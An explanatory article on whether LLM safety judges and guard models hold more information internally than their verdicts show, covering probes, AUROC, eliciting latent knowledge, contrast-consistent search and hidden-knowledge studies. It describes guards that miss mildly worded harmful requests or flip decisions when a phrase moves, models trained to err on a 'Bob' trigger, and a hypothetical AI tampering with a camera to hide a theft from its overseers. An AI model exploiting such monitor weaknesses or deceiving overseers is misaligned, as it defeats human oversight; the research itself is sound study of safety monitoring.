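# Do LLM safety judges know more internally than their verdicts show?

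## Safety judges, probes, and what "knowing more" means

A safety judge is a language model that assesses whether another model's answer or action is harmful or breaks a policy. Developers rely on such judges because no team of people could read everything that deployed models write. The judge's output, called its verdict, is usually one word, "safe" or "unsafe", but sometimes a score or a choice between two answers. The judge uses billions of parameters to compute this verdict, and anyone who runs it on their own hardware can record the intermediate results. A probe is a small classifier trained on those recordings, and it sometimes agrees with the correct labels more often than the verdict does. A better probe score doesn't establish that the judge knew the right answer and failed to give it, though that may be true in some cases. The reason lies in how the verdict and the probe score are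 each produced.

### Where judges work

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge broadly as a system that takes one or more items and a context, and returns an evaluation. The context contains the instructions and the rubric (the written criteria or policy to apply). The judge returns a label or score for a single item, or a preference between two. A guard model is a judge trained specifically to label content safe or unsafe, usually for use as a filter.

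*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) divides the work of judges into measuring performance, improving models and producing data. Safety judges do all three. To measure how often a new model complies with dangerous requests, a developer sends it a benchmark of such requests and has a judge count the harmful replies. Guard models screen users' messages before the main model sees them and screen its answers before users do. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers use the same guards to score simulated attacks. In training, a judge's scores can serve as the reward. An error in filtering lets one bad answer through, but consistent errors in a reward train the next model to write the kinds of bad answers the judge misses.

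### From prompt to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model from Meta whose prompt has four parts: a policy with numbered categories of harm, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the output format. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant says to steal one from the zoo. The guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under the category of criminal planning.

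Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers. At every token, each layer computes an update from the current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and the vectors at each layer and token are the model's activations. Information flows only forward through the text, so only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole prompt, which contains the policy, question, reply and requested format.

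After the last layer the model has to turn that vector, $h$, into a word. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and obtains one score, or logit, per token (the formula omits a rescaling step):

$$z = W_U\,h$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same formula for earlier layers, where it shows what the model would output if computation stopped there. The judge normally outputs the token with the highest logit. The verdict margin is the difference between the two logits that matter,

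$$m = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}},$$

and it carries more than the word does, because a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 8 both produce "unsafe". If only those two tokens count, the probability of "unsafe" is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Guards vary in the details. Llama Guard's score is the probability of its first output token, while *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the leading candidates that contain "yes", does the same for "no", and so pools variants in spelling and capitals.

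The margin is $m = (u_{\text{unsafe}} - u_{\text{safe}})\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final vector and each $u$ is a row of $W_U$. The verdict therefore depends on how far $h$ points along one direction, which the judge's training has fixed. A linear probe also measures how far a vector points along one direction, but a researcher chooses that direction using correct labels and can choose it in an earlier layer.

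Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, including those in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which fits probes to predict whether a verdict is correct. The probe's position matters for these judges because the state just before the verdict already reflects the written reasoning, while the state at the end of the original prompt precedes it.

### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects answers with known labels, runs the judge on each with its usual prompt, and saves the vector $h_i$ at one layer and token, without changing the judge's weights. The last token is a common choice. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared it with averaging over tokens and with a learned weighting, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. The system prompt in their deception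 data contained the word "honest" or "deceptive", so they took activations only from the words of the answer to avoid fitting the probe to those labels in the prompt. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one whose probe does best on part of the training data.

There are two standard ways to find the direction. The simpler one subtracts class averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

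Here each $\mu$ is the mean activation vector of its class. The other is logistic regression with an $L_2$ penalty. With $y_i = 1$ for harmful answers and $y_i = 0$ for harmless ones, it looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalizes confident mistakes, and the last term penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Bajwa and Poesio used, has 4,096 numbers in each activation vector. With 500 training examples in a space that large, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. To score a new answer, the researcher runs the judge on it, takes the vector from the same place and computes $w\cdot h$, plus $b$ for logistic regression.

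The two methods can give different directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out that when another feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the overlap, which may improve classification while moving the probe away from the feature itself. Subtracting means avoids this tilt, but it also picks up anything else that differs on average between the classes. For example, if the harmful answers in the training set are longer on average, $w$ will partly reflect length.

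### A small example

In a made-up example, a judge assesses six answers, three harmful and three harmless, and someone has already fitted a probe on other data.

| Answer | Correct label | Verdict margin | Verdict | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Instructions for burgling a neighbour's house | harmful | +2.1 | unsafe | +1.8 |
| B. Friendly advice on talking an aunt into signing over her flat | harmful | −0.4 | safe | +1.1 |
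| C. A medicine dose ten times too high | harmful | −1.5 | safe | +0.3 |
| D. How to kill a frozen computer process | harmless | +0.6 | unsafe | +0.5 |
| E. A refusal to write a phishing email | harmless | −0.9 | safe | −0.7 |
| F. A bread recipe | harmless | −1.2 | safe | −1.4 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. There are nine such pairs here. By verdict margin, A beats all three harmless answers, B beats E and F but loses to D, and C loses to all three. That makes five pairs out of nine, an AUROC of 0.56, barely above guessing. By probe score, A and B win all their pairs and C loses only to D, so the probe gets eight out of nine, or 0.89. The gap, meaning how much better the probe agrees with the correct labels than the same judge's verdict does on the same items, is 0.33. (When answers come in matched pairs, some studies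 count only the comparison inside each pair and call the result paired accuracy.)

AUROC depends only on how the margins order the answers. If every margin in the table fell by three, the judge would call all six answers safe, but its AUROC would still be 5/9. This is why a fair comparison uses the margin. If the same judge is scored only on the words "safe" and "unsafe", with half a point for each tie, it gets 4.5 out of 9, which is exactly chance, and the probe's gain looks slightly larger than it is.

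### Three claims inside one word

"The judge knows" can mean that the correct label can be decoded from the judge's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, or that the judge used this information when it decided. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) separate these three claims and leave the last one open for the judges they study.

A probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, but this is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations, which suggests that networks encode a good deal of information they don't need.

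To show that activations influence the verdict, a researcher has to alter them while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and prompted it to complete the text with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, saved the activations, and copied them one place at a time into the Chicago run, recording $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ after each swap. This equals the difference between the two logits, so it is a verdict margin. It changed most when they swapped activations over the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the final token.

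Such a result still doesn't show what the altered activations represent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard that flagged only 26% of a set of harmful but mildly worded requests. Adding half of the average activation shift from mild to blunt wording, without changing the text, raised the rate to 91%. Adding a random direction of the same size left it between 26% and 28%, so the increase didn't come from just any change of that size. But a direction learned from harmless text worked nearly as well, which suggests that the intervention changed the guard's representation of how blunt the requests were and left its assessment of their harm largely unchanged.

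Use is the hardest of the three to establish. One test removes the probe's direction from the activations,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and checks whether the verdict changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an unchanged verdict proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A changed one is also ambiguous, because erasure may damage other information along with its target, just as a push along some direction may open a route that lay idle in the ordinary run.

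If a judge's activations contain the right label but the judge outputs the wrong one, the information either played no part in that verdict or was outweighed by something else. "Hidden knowledge" therefore can't require that the verdict made full use of the information. The interesting hypothesis is the weaker one that the judge formed a correct assessment, which could have guided the verdict, but the verdict did not reflect it. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which seeks ways to make models report what they have internally worked out, concerns the same situation. With current methods, decoding the right label from the activations is necessary evidence for this hypothesis, but far from sufficient.

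### What a wrong verdict can mean

The hypothesis has competitors, because a judge can go wrong in several ways.

A judge that gives the wrong verdict may never have formed a correct assessment, perhaps because it did not recognise the danger. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tests for this in models that judge images by adding a factual question to the request for a safety verdict, such as whether the item on the saucer is a laundry detergent pod. A model that misidentifies the pod has missed the hazard. One that identifies the pod but still returns "safe" has detected the hazard without reflecting it in the verdict, though it may not have combined the details into a judgment of danger. A probe could do that instead, because if the activations register a pod, a saucer and a child, a classifier trained on labels can learn the combination. *Understanding AI from the Inside*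 distinguishes between a property that the activations encode and one that can merely be computed from them.

The judge may instead have formed a correct assessment but expressed it badly. Its margin may rank the answers well but have its zero point in the wrong place, or an awkward output format may distort its verdict. Lek and colleagues show that some guards can change their decision on a request when the phrase "credit card details" moves to another position in the sentence. Bad expression could explain this, but so could a judge that reacts to a phrase without assessing anything. Both explanations fit equally well, and we can't distinguish them from the verdicts alone.

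A third possibility is that the judge applied a different standard from the one behind the labels. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to consider only the categories listed in its prompt, partly by deleting a violated category from the policy and changing the label to "safe". Llama Guard may therefore be following its policy correctly when it calls violent text "safe". The labels also depend on who assigns them. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three judges label responses to conversations in which a user presses the model to agree. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two general-purpose models agreed with each other at 0.80, but a version of Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. A probe trained on labels from one source learns that source's standard, so it will beat a judge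 that faithfully applied a different standard when both are scored on those labels.

### Why a probe can win without hidden knowledge, and how to check

The probe is trained on correct labels, often hundreds of them, while the judge typically gets none, which gives the probe an advantage unrelated to what the judge represents. With thousands of numbers per example, the probe can also memorise. The shuffled-label control addresses memorising: the researcher randomly shuffles the training labels, then fits and tests the same probe again. On clean test data the result should be close to 0.5, and a higher figure points to leakage between training and test data or another flaw in the procedure. Belinkov describes a related measure, selectivity, which subtracts a probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes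 low selectivity. Shuffling can't show that the probe detects harm, because it breaks every link between label and text, including links to length or tone, so a probe that measures only length still passes. It also doesn't remove the advantage the probe gets from labels. To remove that, the researcher has to give the judge labels too, as worked examples in its prompt, as fine-tuning data, or at least to set its threshold.

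Surface cues such as length, position or tone need their own controls. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on representations that lacked the target concept. The probes were about 50% accurate when no other feature correlated with the concept, and their accuracy rose as the correlation with another feature grew. Li and colleagues found strong correlations of this kind in safety data. In one of their scenarios, which varied the persona in the conversation, response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama, and a probe beat the length baseline in only one of four model families, by 2.5 percentage points. In another scenario, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels.

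The remedy is to fit a classifier on the surface features alone and score it, then remove their influence from the activations, or balance the data, and refit the probe. Matched pairs that differ only in the property of interest are better still. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of counterfactual data, though it notes that such data is harder to get. Removal covers only the features that someone thought to measure, and where harmful answers really are longer, removing the influence of length also discards some information about harm.

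A probe can also rely on a sophisticated cue that is still the wrong one. Li and colleagues describe a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which the model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave this example 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe responses gave it 0.069. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and the response was safe. But a researcher who used the request probe to assess responses would rank this refusal among the most dangerous items in the set. Testing only on harmful requests helps, because a probe then can't identify unsafe responses just by detecting harmful requests. In that test, their response probe still reached 0.973 on Llama.

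Testing a probe on held-out data helps show whether it has learned only the features of one dataset. The minimum is an ordinary split into training and test items, but this can fail without anyone noticing. In the earlier part of Li and colleagues' study, the same requests appeared in more than one row, so some test items had in effect been in the training set. They later kept all copies of a request on one side of the split. A stricter test uses a kind of data that the probe never saw, from another source or about another type of harm. Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on such data, because a probe can succeed on familiar data by learning correlates of the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. If a probe's performance collapses on new data, it had probably learned something specific to the old data.

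The remaining possibility is that a probe may lead because the verdict was weak. Perhaps the prompt was vague, the threshold was off, or the comparison used only the judge's word when the margin was available. A probe should therefore be compared with the strongest verdict available: the margin, from a clear prompt with the full rubric, with room for reasoning if that helps, and with both orders tested when the judge compares two answers. Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline matters, though they compare probes on one model with other models acting as judges. In their test with varied framings of a request, the probes scored 0.40 AUROC higher than a detector that searched responses for sixteen refusal patterns. Compared with the best single judge, the probes scored 0.018 higher at recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower at predicting unsafe responses. Li and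 colleagues picked both the best judge and the best probe after seeing the results, so differences that small don't show which is better. The 0.40 lead came mostly from the weakness of the detector.

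## Facts that language models hold but do not state

Probes and verdicts are easiest to compare on questions of fact, such as who wrote a book or which company built a bus, because the correct label doesn't depend on a rubric. Most of the evidence that models hold facts they don't state comes from such questions. These experiments grew out of an older worry about AI systems that nobody can check by looking.

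### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict that footage, but people watching the footage can't see it.

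The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. This is close to what a probe does, and Christiano and colleagues explain how it could fail. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the same footage. Both fit the training data perfectly if people's answers are all correct. If some are wrong, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only in cases that people would get wrong. As the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out,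 the footage is identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera and taken it, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases.

A probe fitted to human labels may learn to predict what the labeller would say rather than what is true. High accuracy on data that people can label doesn't rule this out.

### Contrast-consistent search

One way around the labeller is to use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which looks for a direction in the activations that behaves logically. For each yes-or-no question, they write one text that answers it "Yes", $x_i^+$, and one that answers it "No", $x_i^-$. They run the model on both and record the activations. All the "Yes" texts share an ending, as do all the "No" texts, so they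 subtract the mean activation of each group to remove that difference. A linear probe then turns each activation vector into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term of the loss penalises the probe when its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to one. A probe could satisfy this term by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 0.05, so a probe that detects falsehood can score as well as one that detects truth. Burns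 and colleagues tested the probe both ways, with high outputs read as true and then as false, and reported the higher test-set accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 62.8% accurate, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues shifted the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. A badly placed threshold therefore accounted for more than half of the original gap between CCS and the models' answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

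The most suggestive result came from a test with misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note in a footnote that correctly answered examples affected the models in much the same way. The unfamiliar format may therefore have caused the drop, rather than the model copying the errors while still representing the correct answers internally. Most of the other models were robust to the prefix.

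### What the unsupervised probe finds

CCS depends on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this is false, and their proof takes one line. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Take the probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

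$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1. Every such property reaches the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't show that training will find an arbitrary property, only that the loss gives no reason to prefer truth, so the result depends on which feature happens to be prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues then made other features prominent. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt at random with the word "Banana" or "Shed". The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead identified the final word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt reported the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In a third, the prompt only described Alice's general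 attitude, and almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her view on the questions her attitude affected. A probe that predicts Alice's view is a small-scale version of the human simulator, and it appeared here without any human labels.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains what goes wrong with CCS. The method's normalisation removes the most salient difference between the two texts in a pair, which is their wording, and CCS assumes that the next most salient difference is knowledge. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), also argue that probing for truth faces conceptual as well as empirical obstacles. CCS's accuracy isn't good evidence that a model has hidden knowledge.

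### Probes trained on true and false statements

A probe trained with labels has less freedom to settle on an irrelevant feature. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two models with about seven billion parameters each, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on the activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. The probe detects a difference between how a model processes true and false text. The word "lying" in the title overstates this, because the models read the statements but didn't assert them.

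*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studied models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. The same models answer correctly without the name, so their errors don't come from a lack of ability. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still found the right answer when "Bob" was present. This shows that a model can output one answer while a probe recovers another, but not how often that happens when a model goes wrong without being trained to.

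### Where in an answer the signal sits

The best-known study of ordinary errors is *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024). They had four models from the Mistral and Llama families give free-form answers on ten datasets, and fitted linear probes at every layer and token to predict whether each answer was wrong. If a model asked for the capital of Connecticut writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", its correctness depends only on "Hartford", which Orgad and colleagues call the exact answer tokens. The probes predict errors well immediately after the question, less well as the model writes, and best at the exact answer, with a smaller improvement again near the end.

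The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The first column shows the best of four scores computed from the answer's logits. The second shows the better of two versions of P(True), the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. P(True) is in effect the model's graded verdict on its own answer. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

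| Model and task | Answer logits | P(True) | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The probe beats P(True) by 0.10 to 0.47. Its lead over the logits is less consistent, and for Llama it is only 0.04 on trivia and 0.06 on mathematics. In those two cases, most of the information was available from the output, but asking the model for a verdict was a poor way to get it.

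Some of the probe's success may depend little on the particular answer. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 before the model had written anything. Orgad and colleagues interpret this early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. A probe can get a good AUROC across many questions just by detecting which ones are hard.

Their next experiment avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to pick one, which raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gains were small where the model was already mostly right, and as large as 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer or its answers varied. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still keep giving an incorrect one. Grouping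 the questions this way somewhat exaggerates the probe's advantage. If a model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, a majority vote always fails, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will look better. The improvement across whole tasks is stronger evidence.

Probes that Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset did badly on others. Most scored above 0.5, but the researchers used the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, and that measure can't fall below 0.5. The probes did little better than the best logit method, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions. The researchers infer that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read a judge's "real opinion" with a probe trained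 on a different task.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the comparison of answers to one question into a definition. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including paraphrases, and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones. Let $S(q,a)$ be any score for answer $a$ that uses information from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact according to $S$ is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

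$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big].$$

This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question, except that ties get no credit. It only compares answers to the same question, so recognising which questions are hard doesn't improve the result.

An external score may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe, their internal score, with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

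One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are correct, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma, a model from Google, gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. P(True), the probability the model gives when asked to verify an answer, was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". It ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in five of eight pairs. The probe did so in all eight, scoring "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080 and the highest-ranked wrong answer at 0.065. But these scores are all below 0.5, the usual threshold, so a probe labelling each answer separately would mark even the correct ones wrong. Perfect knowledge, in the sense of ranking every correct answer above every wrong one, therefore doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

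The full study covers about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe outperformed the external scores in all twelve combinations of three models and four types of question. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand when the model had not produced it, and in 9% of the questions the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one.

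The practical gain from using the probe is smaller. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. The probe reached 32.0% when the correct answer was added by hand wherever the models had failed to sample it, so much of what the probe could recognise was of no use because the models never generated it.

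Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions from those in the test, mostly ones the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to read existing knowledge rather than pick up new facts. The probe still had the usual advantage of training on labels, in this case thousands of them. Their definition also requires the probe to beat every external score, and comparing it with three can't establish that.

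### Differences of confidence

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already tested part of this objection on the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's answers with a probe's and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. If a model holds the truth but states a falsehood, the probe should be confidently right where the answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call these cases "deception", though they make no claim about intentions. In a second type, which they call confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In a third, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others.

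Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets, and in those the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The probe's advantage on these datasets came largely from better calibration, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. Confident contradictions were common on the third dataset, CREAK, which consists of true and false claims. There the probe on GPT-J was 71.0% accurate, while the model's answers were 50.4% accurate, which is about the level of guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought it likely that a better one existed, especially for CREAK. Poor prompting is therefore a likelier explanation for the CREAK result, their clearest case of apparent hidden knowledge, than for the results on the other two datasets.

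They ran two further tests that later studies seldom repeat. In the first, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, which gave the model the same kind of labels as the probe. The fine-tuned model's answers were then more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, and less accurate by 1.7 on the remaining dataset. In the second, they averaged the probe's probabilities with the model's own. For GPT-J on science questions, the answers alone were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6%, and the combination 90.5%. Since the combination was more accurate than the probe alone, the output carried some information that the linear probe had missed, so it wasn't just a distorted version of what the probe read.

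These were small models from before 2022, and calibration can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. The fine-tuning result is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that at least part of a typical gap measures the value of labels.

### Recall or truth

A probe can also be more accurate than the model's output without detecting truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, even if what it recalls doesn't answer the question. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The answer is wrong, but the model is drawing on a strong association, much as it does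 when it answers correctly. By contrast, a model that names a city for someone it has no information about is only guessing.

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name, so that later tokens couldn't use it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If an error depended on the name more than correct answers do on average, they called it associated, and otherwise unassociated. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then trained detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers:

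| Detector (Llama) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The method in the last row uses monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page and no information from the model. It detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. A probe can evidently score around 0.9 on a typical mix of errors by detecting which subjects are obscure.

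The drop on associated errors is large, partly because of how these errors are defined. Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depend on the subject as much as correct answers do, so a detector that relies on this dependence will struggle to tell them apart. They argue that there is little else to detect. On associated errors, the best probe scored 0.69 and the probability of the answer scored 0.49, a gap of 0.20, compared with 0.07 on unassociated errors. The activations therefore held some information that the output probabilities lacked, but far too little to rely on. Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the model to verify its answers, so we don't know how well its verdicts would have done.

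Associated errors also account for a larger share of errors on better-known subjects, rising from about 1% for the least popular to about 29% for the most popular, based on the shares Cheang and colleagues report. A test set full of obscure people will therefore make a probe look better than it would be on the questions users tend to ask.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, give a more favourable account of the signal. They also blocked attention, but here from the key words of the question, and checked whether a probe changed its prediction about the answer. They call the signal question-anchored if the prediction changed and answer-anchored if it did not. Answer-anchored predictions stayed the same even when they gave the model the answer without any question. The pattern held across twelve models and four datasets. Question-anchored cases tended to involve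 popular subjects and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure subjects. Two detectors that treated the two kinds of signal differently did better than a single probe. On Llama-3-8B, the better detector raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.79 on another.

Luo and colleagues treat both signals as encodings of truthfulness. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which they replaced the key words of a correctly answered question with those of another question. Where the signal was question-anchored, the probe often switched its prediction to "wrong", so its prediction depended on how the answer related to the question. But an answer paired with a random question usually has no association with it, and Cheang and colleagues agree that probes catch errors of that kind. The decisive test would use wrong answers that are strongly associated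 with the question, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, and Luo and colleagues don't report results for such errors separately. Where the signal is answer-anchored, the probe makes the same prediction without the question, so it can't be checking whether the answer fits the question. It may be detecting how plausible or typical the answer looks.

So the two studies are compatible. Probes detect something about how an answer relates to its question, but current evidence suggests it is closer to how strongly the model associates the two than to whether the answer is true.

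### From answering to judging

Most of these experiments required the model to produce an answer, whereas a judge is given one and only has to recognise whether it is correct. The most striking form of hidden knowledge, a correct answer that the model never writes in 1,000 attempts, therefore does not arise for judges. Recognition is also easier for these models, as P(True) beat both generation probabilities in every setting in the study by Gekhman and colleagues.

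Their finding of a 40% average gap does carry over to judges, apart from the difference in subject matter. Because P(True) was always the best external score, the gap is between a probe and the model's own graded verdict on an answer it was shown. The probe scored higher in every case. The gap ranged from 14% to 57%, which suggests that its size depends heavily on the model, and the fine-tuning result of Liu and colleagues suggests that it would shrink if the judge also had labels.

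Other findings may not transfer to judges. The signal that Orgad and colleagues found right after the question reflects how likely the model is to answer correctly, so it gives little evidence about an answer that someone else wrote. Strong associations, however, could mislead a judge as easily as they mislead a model writing an answer. A judge that reads "Obama was born in Chicago" also has the two names linked in its weights, and there is no obvious reason why that link would not affect its activations.

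The labels also differ. Gekhman and colleagues took correct answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so their probe had no labeller's opinion to imitate. A probe on a safety judge, however, learns from labellers' decisions, including the mistaken ones. Christiano and colleagues expected training to favour the human simulator in this situation.

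## Judges choosing between two answers when the better one looks worse

Many judges choose between two answers instead of assessing one at a time. In safety work, the question may be which answer is less harmful. Comparing answers introduces cues unrelated to quality, because one answer has to come first and one is usually longer.

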